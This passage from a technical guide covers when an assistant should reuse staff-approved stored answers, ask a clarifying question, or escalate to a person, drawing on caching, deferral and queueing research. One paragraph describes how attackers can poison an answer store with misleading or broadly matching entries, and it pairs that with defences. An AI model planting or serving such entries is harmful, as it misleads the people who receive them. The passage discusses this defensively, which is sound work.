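An average score can hide a mismatch that makes the answer wrong. Suppose the approved instructions for cancelling an order have five conditions, one of which is that the order has not been sent. If the other four have full support and this one scores 0.2, the average mismatch is only 0.16, even though the order has already been sent. SafeCache therefore checks separately for contradictions, and any contradiction prevents direct reuse. Clear matches go straight to the user, some uncertain ones go to a language model for checking, and the remaining questions get a newly written answer. In an assistant backed by staff, those remaining questions would go to a person.

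Pan and colleagues tested this on 3,225 pairs of stored and new requests. The stored answer was still valid in 1,667 pairs, and in the other 1,558 something had changed, such as a date, a permission or the state of a booking.

| Method | Right reuse, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of reused |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, most cautious setting | 36.4% | 0.18% |
| SafeCache, balanced setting | 40.2% | 0.37% |
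| Similarity threshold of 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% |
| Evidence check adapted from Shah | 0.5% | 2.1% |

SafeCache is far safer than a threshold of 0.90 at about the same coverage. Its advantage over a threshold of 0.99 is much smaller, probably because roughly three-quarters of the valid pairs had almost identical wording. Customers rarely repeat each other that closely, so the test is weak evidence of how the two would compare on live questions. SafeCache's extraction rules also cover only the kinds of condition that Pan and colleagues anticipated. In the most cautious setting, all nine wrong reuses involved a change in the state of a conversation, which is another reason to treat follow-ups strictly.

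### Keeping customers apart

Before applying the other rules, a company that runs assistants for several businesses should limit the search to entries that belong to the asker's organisation and that the asker has permission to see. If one shop accepts returns for 14 days and another for 30, a search across both shops' entries could give a customer the wrong shop's answer to an identical question. It could also show one firm's customers confidential guidance meant for another firm's managers.

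Atalar and colleagues use the same principle for facts such as a city or language. Their system treats two requests as infinitely far apart unless these facts match exactly, so an answer about Paris is never reused for a question about Lyon. But each extra fact splits the store further, as separate partitions for doctors would, so they recommend separating entries only by facts that change the answer.

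Separation also limits the damage from planted entries. If an attacker can get a misleading answer into a store, or word an entry so that many later questions match it, other people will receive what the attacker chose. Human approval is a good defence as long as nothing bypasses it. Only named staff should be able to add or change entries, and they should read the stored question as carefully as the answer, since the question determines who will receive it. A log of every reuse lets the operator contact anyone who received a bad answer. Condition checks may help too. In a test with requests designed to trigger unsafe reuse, SafeCache reused no answers, while a similarity threshold of 0.90 reused answers for 23% of them.

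### When to ask the user instead

Sometimes the assistant needs one more detail before it can use an approved answer. "How long do I have to return this?" might have one answer for clothes and another for electronics. Without a rule for missing details, the assistant would in effect guess. It could escalate, but a staff member would first ask what the customer had bought, and the assistant can ask that immediately.

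Too many questions are a nuisance, so the assistant needs a way to decide when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would reply to a question in each case, and estimates how much the reply would improve the assistant's response. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household-planning test with simulated users, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

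The same study found that asking was often no help when users could easily correct a wrong response. Patients often cannot tell when advice is wrong, so a medical assistant has more reason to ask first.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared asking with answering at once. The reasoning extends to a choice between asking and escalating, where asking is better if

$$p\,E>q+r$$

Here p is the chance that the user's reply will make reuse possible, E is the loss from an escalation, q is the loss from asking the extra question, and r is the expected loss if the user replies wrongly and so gets the wrong answer. An escalation can mean hours of waiting, while a short question takes seconds, so q rarely matters much. Even a reply that doesn't make reuse possible gives staff a detail they would have needed. The decision mostly depends on r. Asking "Clothes or electronics?" is safe because the customer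 certainly knows, but asking "Did your operation have any complications?" is risky because a patient may be unsure what counts.

### Whether the rules leave anything to reuse

With this many rules, almost every question can end up with staff. The evidence check in Pan and colleagues' comparison, which required matching versions and supporting text, left just 0.5% coverage. SafeCache's contradiction check flagged 9,729 of 13,911 test decisions, but 3,169 of those flagged could have safely reused the stored answer. A second check by a language model recovered 1,656 of these good matches.

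Removing the contradiction check reduced correct reuse from 40.2% to 31.9% of requests and raised the share of reused answers that were wrong from 0.37% to 0.94%. Presumably the remaining limits had to become much stricter to compensate. A precise rule can allow a lower threshold elsewhere, so adding one doesn't always reduce coverage.

Each rule's effect should be measured separately. For every question with a match above the threshold, the software should record all the rules that would block it, even those that would run after the first refusal. Otherwise, a question that several rules would have blocked will be counted only under the rule that runs first. The software should also save the answer it would have sent. Staff answer the blocked questions anyway, so a reviewer can compare their replies with the saved answers with little extra work.

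Suppose that 400 of 1,000 questions have a match above the threshold. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Rule | Questions it blocks | Questions only it blocks | Of these, stored answer right | Of these, stored answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's own record | 60 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Date or policy | 50 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Earlier messages | 70 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| Asker's situation | 40 | 25 | 22 | 3 |

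Another 40 questions each break two rules, so the four rules together block 180 and reduce coverage from 40% to 22%. Of the 140 questions blocked by a single rule, 95 would have received a wrong answer. The date rule is worth refining, perhaps by linking each entry to one section of a policy so that unrelated amendments do not block it. The situation rule blocks 22 good answers to stop three bad ones, which may still be worthwhile if those three could have put someone in hospital.

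### The checks in order

The clarifying question comes last in the order below, which saves both sides effort because the assistant asks it only when the reply could still lead to reuse. The examples are messages to a hospital's assistant from patients who have had cataract surgery, and the details of the entries are invented.

| Check | "When can I wash my hair after surgery?" | "And when can I drive?" | "Can I fast next week?" |
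|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search only entries the asker may see | This hospital's patient entries | This hospital's patient entries | This hospital's patient entries |
| 2. Complete a follow-up, or escalate | Already complete | Becomes "When can I drive after cataract surgery?" | Already complete |
| 3. Send personal-record questions to the record or a person | Not personal | Not personal | Not personal |
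| 4. Escalate if the answer could seriously harm some askers | Approver found no such group | Approver found no such group | Dangerous for some patients, so a nurse answers |
| 5. Escalate if the entry is out of date or covers another period | Current | Current | |
| 6. Escalate if the score is below the threshold | Above it | Above it | |
| 7. Ask for one missing detail, or escalate | Nothing missing, so reuse the answer | Entry covers private cars only, so ask "Do you drive for work?" Reuse it if the reply is "No"; otherwise a person answers | |

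## Weighing a wrong answer against an unnecessary escalation

Once a question has passed the other checks, the assistant still has to decide whether the stored answer is a good enough match to reuse. That depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be compared with an unnecessary escalation.

### The expected-cost rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the stored answer is right for the new question
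- W, the cost of giving someone a wrong answer
- L, the cost of one escalation in staff time and delay
- h, the probability that the person who takes the question gets it wrong.

Reuse costs (1 − p)W on average, because the loss occurs only when the answer is wrong. Escalation always costs L, plus hW on average for the person's own mistakes. The assistant should therefore reuse the answer when

$$(1-p)W < L+hW$$

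Dividing by W and rearranging gives the lowest p at which reuse is worthwhile:

$$p > 1-h-\frac{L}{W}$$

Suppose an escalation costs £8 and staff get 2% of answers wrong. If a wrong answer costs £200, the assistant should reuse a stored answer only when p, the probability that it is right, is above 1 − 0.02 − 8/200, or 0.94. A person should therefore handle a question whose stored answer has a 90% chance of being right, because reuse would cost £20 on average and escalation £12, including the cost of staff errors. If a wrong answer costs only £20, the threshold falls to 0.58, and the assistant should reuse that same answer because reuse would cost £2 on average and escalation £8.40.

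A bar of 0.58 lets through some answers that have about a four in ten chance of being wrong, so an operator who gets this result should check that W includes all the harm a wrong answer can do. A customer who spots the mistake will be annoyed and will probably ask for a person anyway, so W should include both the annoyance and the escalation. If the customer misses the mistake, they may act on it, which can do far more harm.

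The rule also requires p to match the actual chance that the answer is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same bar in *Act or Escalate?*, assuming the person never errs, and show that overestimating p by a fixed amount lowers the bar by that amount. If the assistant overestimates p by five points, a bar of 0.94 works like one of 0.89, and the assistant answers the £200 question above at an expected cost of £20 when asking a person would have cost £12.

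Such overestimates can be large. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. On multiple-choice medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that used this measure without correcting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best policy that learned from experts' replies. The next section explains how to estimate p from an assistant's own traffic.

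Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, because language models use very different thresholds when they decide for themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. Some models escalated half the time when the likely accuracy was about 54%, while others still escalated most cases when it was above 91%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

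### When the cost of an error is uncertain

Few operators can put an exact figure on W, but they may not need one. With L at £8 and h at 2%, the bar moves like this:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Lowest p for reuse |
|---|---|
| £10 | 0.18 |
| £20 | 0.58 |
| £40 | 0.78 |
| £100 | 0.90 |
| £200 | 0.94 |
| £400 | 0.96 |

An operator who thinks W lies somewhere between £100 and £400 needs a closer estimate only for questions with p between 0.90 and 0.96. Stored answers above that range are worth reusing, and questions below it should go to a person. Between £10 and £40, the threshold for reuse moves by 60 percentage points, so a careful estimate of W matters most when mistakes are cheap. However large W becomes, the threshold never rises above 0.98, the accuracy of the staff, because a stricter one would replace some stored answers with less reliable ones from people.

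If W varies unpredictably, the operator should average the costs and then calculate the bar. Suppose nine wrong answers in ten cost £20 and the tenth costs £200. The average is £38, which gives a bar of 0.77. Calculating a bar for each cost and averaging the bars would give 0.62, which is too low because it underweights the rare expensive mistake.

It is better still to separate in advance the questions where a wrong answer would be expensive. With a single bar of 0.77, the assistant would reuse an answer with p of 0.85 that would cost £200 if wrong. The expected cost of reuse is £30, against £12 for asking a person. The assistant would also escalate a question with p of 0.70 where a wrong answer would cost £20, although escalating costs £8.40 and reuse has an expected cost of £6. Whoever approves an entry is already thinking about whom it could hurt, so approval is a good time to assign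 its cost band.

### A freshly written answer as a third option

A language model could also write a new answer and send it without review. If that answer has probability g of being right and costs c to produce, its expected cost is (1 − g)W + c. The assistant should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost.

Suppose g is 0.90 and c is 10p. When a mistake costs £20, the model's new answer has an expected cost of £2.10, compared with £8.40 for asking a person. Reuse must now also cost less than the new answer, which requires p above g − c/W, or 0.895. A stored answer with p of 0.70 was worth reusing when the only alternative was a person, but it no longer is. When a mistake costs £200, the new answer has an expected cost of £20.10 and asking a person £12, so the threshold for reuse stays at 0.94.

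An unreviewed answer therefore has to meet nearly the same standard as a stored one before it can replace a person. By the end of the study, experts approved about 85% of CataractBot's drafts, which would be too few if each mistake cost £200. An operator can estimate g for a newer model by having staff mark a sample of its answers.

Thresholds from caching research don't transfer because they in effect set g to 1 in the same formula. If a mistake costs £20, reuse would then require p above 0.995, because the alternative would be a perfect answer for £0.10.

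### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The rule is a version of one that Chow (1970) derived in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories. Chow let the system reject an input it was unsure about. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. In the terms used here, c is L/W and h is zero.

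*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule only requires the system to determine whether its confidence is above a threshold. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 is irrelevant. But the rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. This is another reason to treat topics separately in an answer store.

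Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of what happens afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addresses this with "learning to defer", in which the decision to hand over a case also depends on how well the next decision-maker is likely to do. It proves that rejection with a constant penalty is the special case in which that decision-maker does equally well on every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, if consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right on that input. The paper also allows for a penalty for each consultation, which corresponds to L/W.

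*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extends the idea to several experts. The arithmetic is the same, but each person has their own L and h. Suppose asking a coordinator costs £4 and asking a surgeon costs £20, and that the coordinator errs 10% of the time and the surgeon 1%. If a mistake costs £20, the coordinator is much the better choice, with an expected total cost of £6 against £20.20 for the surgeon. If a mistake costs £200, the surgeon is slightly better, at £22 against £24.

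### How the person does on the hard questions

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide those cases itself, even when its confidence is low. The doctor's accuracy across all patients is irrelevant, because the doctor would see only the cases the model passes on.

An assistant with an answer store similarly selects which questions reach staff. Suppose staff used to answer all 1,000 questions and got 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. If they made 4 of those mistakes on 800 routine questions and 16 on 200 difficult ones, their error rate on the difficult questions was 8%. Once the assistant takes over the routine questions, staff answer only the difficult ones, so the relevant error rate is 8%. If a mistake costs £200 and an escalation costs £8, the probability of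 being correct that a stored answer needs to be worth reusing falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

Staff may instead do best where the stored answer is doubtful, because they can often open a record or ask a follow-up question. An operator can test this by having a second expert answer a sample of escalated questions without seeing the first reply. The sample should concentrate on questions near the bar, because a small change in h would affect only those.

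Mozannar and Sontag also show that a model does better when it is trained to compensate for the expert's weaknesses than when it is trained without regard to the expert. An answer store could similarly collect entries on the questions that front-line staff answer least reliably. A specialist's approved answer about an obscure leave rule may be more useful than another entry on resetting passwords, even if fewer people ask about the rule.

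### When the queue is full

So far L has been a fixed £8. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise that assumption, which is common in research on deferral. A team can answer only so many questions an hour, so every escalation can make other people wait longer.

The effect is small until staff are busy and then grows quickly. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which the chance of a delay is modest while doctors are busy less than 80% of the time, and rises sharply after that. With one person who can answer μ questions an hour and λ escalations arriving at random each hour, the average wait is

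$$\text{wait}=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}$$

The table applies this to someone who answers ten questions an hour. It assumes that h is 2% and that each escalation costs £5 in labour plus £2 for every hour that anybody waits because of it.

| Escalations per hour | Average wait | Extra waiting each one causes others | L | Bar if W is £200 | Bar if W is £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | £5.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
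| 8 | 24 minutes | 2 hours | £9.80 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 9 hours | £24.80 | 0.86 | None |

At nine escalations an hour, asking a person about a £20 question costs more than a wrong answer, so the formula would allow the assistant to send even an answer that is certain to be wrong. The assistant would do better to tell the customer that a reply will take a while and let them decide whether to wait.

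Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy becomes more reluctant to escalate as the backlog grows. Saketos and colleagues find the same in a model where experts are always right. In their simulations, policies that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts fell behind, but about as well when experts could answer each question before the next arrived. A heavy workload may also make people less accurate. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) note this about doctors with many patients in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Lower accuracy would raise h and lower the bar further.

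Reusing stored answers more readily whenever the queue is long can be dangerous, though, because whatever caused the queue may also have made those answers wrong. If a company changes its leave policy, hundreds of employees may ask about it on the same morning, just as the stored answers become outdated. It is better to have one person write and approve a new answer, then send it to everyone in the queue who asked the same question.

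No bar can make up for too few staff. Wang and Rachev show that if the questions that must go to a person arrive faster than people can answer them, the operator has to accept either an endlessly growing queue or unsafe answers. In the invented example from the previous section, the eligibility rules and the shortage of good matches left staff with 780 of 1,000 questions, or 78 hours of work at six minutes each. If that many arrive every day, ten people on eight-hour shifts could barely keep up, and it would take twelve or thirteen for each to be busy only about 80% of the time.

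Escalating also offsets part of L, because the reply can become a new entry. If approving the entry costs £3 and it saves one later escalation worth £8, the net cost falls from £8 to £3, and the bar for a £200 mistake rises from 0.94 to 0.965. The reply also shows whether the stored answer would have been right. In Saketos and colleagues' simulations, a policy that relied on its early estimates could stop escalating certain kinds of question too soon, and it then received no more expert replies to correct the mistake.

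### Asking a person about part of a case

Another way to reduce L is to ask the expert for less. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this dispatching, and tested it on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose a few for human judgement. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

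$$R_j=\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

The variance measures how much human judgements of that aspect vary in ways the model's scores cannot predict, and β measures how strongly that unexplained part affects the paper's overall score. Asking a person about an aspect is worthwhile only if both are substantial. If the model always scores an aspect too high by the same amount, there is no need to ask, because software can subtract the difference.

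Predictions of a paper's average review score using human judgements on three aspects came within 0.013 points, on a ten-point scale, of predictions using all ten aspects. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (strength of evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have done just as well. Picking the aspects where the model and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most gave clearly worse predictions.

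These results come from human judgements that a language model extracted from old reviews, so no reviewer did the shorter task. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper whether they judge three aspects or ten. The rule also never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects, even when the rule doesn't choose them.

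An answer store could use the same idea by asking staff to confirm one doubtful condition instead of writing a whole reply. A nurse might see the entry on washing hair and the question "Does this also apply after surgery on both eyes?" If that reduced L from £8 to £2, the bar would rise to 0.97 for a £200 mistake and from 0.58 to 0.88 for a £20 mistake, so the assistant could reasonably ask more often. There would be no real saving if the nurse, shown only one condition, missed another that mattered more.

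### What happened when Alibaba's workers took over from AI

The best field evidence on handing customers over to people comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI system that handled certain standard issues and to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the system.

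In chats suitable for the AI, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. In the remaining chats, which people handled in both groups, supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points. Supervisors switched away from those customers less often, presumably because the AI had taken some of their work. These results support counting the effect on other customers as part of L.

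Workers could take over from the AI at any time. An algorithm also transferred chats to them, either because the AI could not solve the problem (a technical escalation) or because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Wang and colleagues compared chats from each kind of escalation with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Duration | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
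|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The durations differ from the published percentages, which treat coefficients on a logarithmic scale as if they were percentages.

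Emotional escalations came late in the conversation, after frustration had built up. In these chats, workers sent fewer messages than in technical escalations (an average of 8.9 against 10.0) and showed less initiative in solving the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought it was too late to turn these chats around and put in less effort. Technical escalations and those that workers started themselves came earlier and went better.

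This is a good reason to escalate early. If a customer replies "That's not what I asked", the assistant should pass the conversation to a person instead of trying the second-best match. Another failed attempt adds delay and may raise h, since the person who takes over will have a more frustrated customer.

The evidence for early escalation is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Alibaba randomised workers but not the timing of escalation. The comparison chats were similar in customer, worker and type of issue, but they included customers who did not become angry. Some customers in the emotional group might have given a person a low rating too. Workers may also have stepped in where they thought they could still help.

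The experiment also does not show how well stored answers work. The AI held whole conversations and carried out tasks, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether each answer was correct, so their results provide no estimate of p. Customers might react differently to a single reply that a person had approved. But customers gave lower ratings when the AI finished alone, and repeat contacts did not clearly rise, which suggests that some customers dislike automated service even when it solves their problem. An operator who finds the same should add that cost to every reuse, whether or not the answer is correct. A cost of £2 per reuse would raise the minimum p for reusing an answer from 0.58 to 0.68 when a mistake costs £20.

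### Costs or an error limit

Many organisations would rather promise that "at most 5% of reused answers will be wrong" than assign a penalty to each mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy has the same form under both approaches, and also when the operator fixes the share of cases to accept. In each case, the policy is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss up to a cut-off, which depends on the approach.

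An error limit applies to the average across all reused answers, so safe answers can offset risky ones and make the cut-off surprisingly low. Suppose 800 questions have p of 0.99, 100 have p of 0.90 and another 100 have p of 0.60. Reusing answers for the first 900 would produce about 18 mistakes, or 2%. The operator could then reuse answers for 77 of the last 100, each with a 40% chance of being wrong, and still stay below 5%. The cost rule judges each question separately, so if a mistake costs £200, the operator would reuse answers for only the first 800.

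An operator can test a limit by working out what it implies about the cost of a mistake. Here the limit accepts answers with p of 0.60. With L at £8 and h at 2%, that makes sense only if a mistake costs no more than about £21, so the limit is too loose for questions about medication.

Pricing errors suits a shop or an internal help desk, where refunds, staff time and lost customers can all be expressed in money. It also lets the threshold for reusing an answer change with the topic and the length of the queue. A limit on the error rate is better when the harm and the labour have no common unit, such as an eye infection and ten minutes of a surgeon's time, or when a contract or regulator specifies the rate. A limit is also easier to audit, and statistical methods described in a later section can help guarantee it. Fixing the share of questions answered by reuse makes sense mainly when staffing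 is fixed, because it controls the workload but lets the error rate vary.

A hospital could use both methods, weighing wrong answers against unnecessary escalations for routine matters such as parking and visiting hours, and setting a strict limit on the error rate for clinical advice. The limit should apply to clinical answers alone. Otherwise, hundreds of correct replies about parking could keep the overall error rate under the limit even if the assistant gave bad advice about eye drops.

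## Choosing a similarity threshold from labelled traffic

The cost rule sets a minimum probability that a stored answer is right, such as 0.94 when a mistake costs £200, but the search returns only a similarity score. An operator can estimate how scores correspond to probabilities by running the search on past questions and having people judge which stored answers would have been right.

### Replaying past questions

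Most organisations have months of questions that staff answered before the assistant began reusing anything. Software takes these questions in the order they arrived, removes any that the eligibility rules would block, finds the nearest stored question for each and records the score. No customer sees the results. An invented extract might look like this:

| Asked | New question | Nearest approved question at the time | Score | Stored answer right? |
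|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Can I stop my plan for a month? | How do I cancel my subscription? | 0.94 | No |
| 9 March | stop plan for 1 month | Can I stop my plan for a month? | 0.97 | Yes |
| 11 March | Do you have student prices? | How much does a subscription cost? | 0.86 | Partly |

The second customer got a better match because staff had answered the first customer and approved the reply on 5 March. A fair replay must compare each question only with entries that existed when the question arrived. If the software searched today's store instead, the question from 4 March would match itself with a score of 1.00, and the replay would greatly overstate how well the assistant could have done.

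Once the software has saved the matches and people have labelled them, trying another threshold takes seconds. Xin and Abouelseoud tested nine thresholds this way on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. Repeating an exhaustive search for every setting in their comparison would have taken about 19 hours, but a single pass with a faster index took minutes.

Their shortcut works because their cache stored every question, whatever the threshold. But when an assistant backed by people reuses an old answer, staff do not write a new one, so the store grows more slowly at a low threshold. A replay that uses every entry staff wrote may therefore overstate coverage at low thresholds.

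### Labelling the matches

The labeller should see the new question and the stored answer, and decide whether the assistant could have sent that answer, word for word, to that person. Hiding the similarity score keeps it from influencing the decision. "Partly" should be one of the choices, because many matches are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The operator should decide how to count "partly" labels before labelling starts, and for medical advice it is safest to count them as wrong.

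The operator needs few labels at scores where nobody would consider reuse. If the threshold will probably end up between 0.92 and 0.98, the operator can divide that range into narrow bands, label a random sample of questions from each, and scale each sample's results up to the total number of questions in its band.

The labelling is manageable. Noshad, Zheng and Wu (*MVR-cache*, 2026) trained a matching system with 3,000 labelled prompts per dataset and found that adding more helped little. They also tried to make labelling cheaper by using GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 wherever the smaller model was confident. This avoided 80.4% of GPT-4 calls, and the two models agreed on 97.1% of the labels the smaller one supplied.

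Agreement between two models doesn't show that either agrees with a person. When Xin and Abouelseoud compared a DeepSeek model's judgements of borderline matches with a human annotator's, the two agreed only 53% of the time, or 71% when the choice was between right and wrong. A newer model may do better, but an operator should test it against a few hundred human labels before using it to produce the rest.

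### Plotting coverage against precision

The operator can sort the labelled matches by score, calculate coverage and precision at every possible threshold, and plot one against the other. Lowering the threshold raises coverage or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) recommends this curve over the more common plot of precision against recall. Coverage can be calculated from the logs, but measuring true recall would require someone to check, for every escalated question, whether any entry in the store could have answered it. Recall based on the nearest entry alone is easier to measure, but it misses cases where the second-nearest entry would have been right.

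The share of questions that have a right match limits how high the curve can go, whatever the embedding model. In Baral and colleagues' test set, that share was 45%. A perfect similarity score would rank all of those questions first, so precision would stay at 100% until coverage reached 45%. Every further reuse would be wrong, and at coverage c the precision would be 0.45/c. At 60% coverage, it could be no higher than 75%. An operator who wants high coverage may therefore need more approved answers, because changing the threshold doesn't raise this limit.

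The area under the curve measures how well precision is maintained as coverage grows, and the maximum possible on this test set is 0.81. The best of nine embedding models reached 0.445, while six general-purpose models reached between 0.354 and 0.380. The gap looked much bigger on the area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.833 against 0.620 to 0.660. That measure uses the score between each question and its listed partner, but a live search returns the highest-scoring entry, which is often a different one when there are thousands of entries.

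Baral and colleagues probably understate precision, because they count any match other than the listed partner as an error, even if it answers the question equally well. Their ranking of models is more useful to an operator than the absolute figures.

After choosing a threshold on traffic from, for example, January to April, the operator should test it unchanged on May and June. When many settings are compared on the same data, the best one may score highest partly because of luck. Xin and Abouelseoud compared a trained verifier with a plain threshold. The verifier's largest advantage was 4.5 percentage points of coverage when they picked its settings after seeing all the results, but only 2.3 points when they chose the settings on earlier search queries and measured them on later ones.

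### Judging the extra answers separately

The precision of all reused answers is a poor guide to whether the threshold should come down. Lowering it doesn't change the answers that the assistant already reuses, so the decision should depend on the additional ones. Their precision is the marginal precision:

$$\text{marginal precision}=\frac{\text{additional right answers}}{\text{additional reused answers}}$$

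Take an invented replay of 1,000 questions:

| Threshold | Answers reused | Wrong | Precision | Additional answers | Wrong among them | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 220 | 4 | 98.2% | | | |
| 0.95 | 400 | 20 | 95.0% | 180 | 16 | 91.1% |
| 0.92 | 500 | 50 | 90.0% | 100 | 30 | 70.0% |

If the cost rule requires 94% accuracy, the operator should not lower the threshold to 0.95, because the 180 answers this adds are only 91% right. The average for all reused answers is still 95% because it includes the 220 safer ones.

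The costs from the previous section confirm this. If a mistake costs £200, reusing the extra 180 answers would cost 16 × £200, or £3,200. Sending those questions to staff would cost £2,160, at £12 each including staff errors. If a mistake costs only £20, reuse would cost £320 and staff £1,512, so the operator should lower the threshold. Lowering it as far as 0.92 would also be worthwhile, since 70% of the answers this adds are right and the required probability is 0.58.

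The 91% estimate is based on 180 answers, 16 of them wrong, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. An operator who wants to be sure about a difference of two or three points needs more labelled answers in that similarity band.

Many developers choose a threshold by maximising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) arrives at 0.80 in this way. In terms of the four outcomes, the formula is

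$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{right reuses}}{2\times\text{right reuses}+\text{wrong reuses}+\text{needless escalations}}$$

F1 gives a wrong answer and a needless escalation the same weight, whatever they cost. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions had a right answer as their nearest match. F1 is then 0.60 at a threshold of 0.98, 0.84 at 0.95 and 0.90 at 0.92, so 0.92 scores highest. If each wrong answer costs £200, the total cost would be £16,000 at 0.92 and £10,160 at 0.98. Sending every question to staff would cost £12,000, which is £4,000 less than using the assistant at the threshold with the best F1 score.

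### Fixed thresholds on chat and search

Xin and Abouelseoud provide the largest public test of fixed thresholds described here. They started with an empty cache, fed in the questions once in their original order and counted a reuse as right if the dataset placed both questions in the same group. Dividing their overall error rate by coverage gives the share of reused answers that were wrong:

| | Threshold | Coverage | Overall error rate | Wrong among reused |
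|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7.1% |
| | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7.4% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.66% | 16.6% |
| | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.37% | 12.6% |

At a threshold of 0.97, about one in six people who received a reused search answer got a wrong one, compared with one in fourteen for chat. The overall error rates are similar, with search slightly lower.

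The answers added by lowering the threshold are wrong even more often. Going from 0.97 to 0.80 adds answers of which 23% are wrong on chat and 52% are wrong on search.

Schroeder and colleagues, who created both datasets, got similar results for chat using the same embedding model. At a threshold of 0.97, they measured 67% coverage and 5.2% overall error.

Few help desks could expect such high coverage, because real customers ask many questions that nobody has asked before. Schroeder and colleagues built the chat dataset by taking 3,500 real prompts and having a language model write up to 23 paraphrases of each, so nearly every prompt had a close paraphrase in the dataset. For the search dataset, they grouped 500,000 real queries by similarity and kept only the largest groups.

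The contrast between chat and search is also hard to interpret. Xin and Abouelseoud plausibly attribute the higher search errors to short queries, which are easy to confuse. But the two datasets also used different embedding models, and a score of 0.97 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.97 from the other.

### Errors that were not errors

On chat, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved coverage, and the share of reused answers that were wrong rose slightly, from 7.1% to 7.4%. This is odd because questions that score above 0.99 are almost identical. The most likely explanation is that many of the answers counted as errors were correct answers mislabelled as wrong.

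Xin and Abouelseoud checked this by hand. They drew 99 matches that scored at least 0.97 from the chat and search datasets and a third dataset of Quora questions. An annotator judged whether the stored answer would work unchanged, without seeing the dataset's label or a language model's earlier classification. In 75 cases, the dataset had labelled the match as wrong but the model had classified the two questions as the same. The annotator agreed with the model's classification in 66 of those (88%). One pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card".

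Much of this comes from how the datasets were built. In the chat data, each of the 3,500 original prompts defines its own group, so if two people asked the same thing, their prompts count as different questions. In the search data, a language model compared queries only within clusters, so equivalent queries in separate clusters could never be in the same group.

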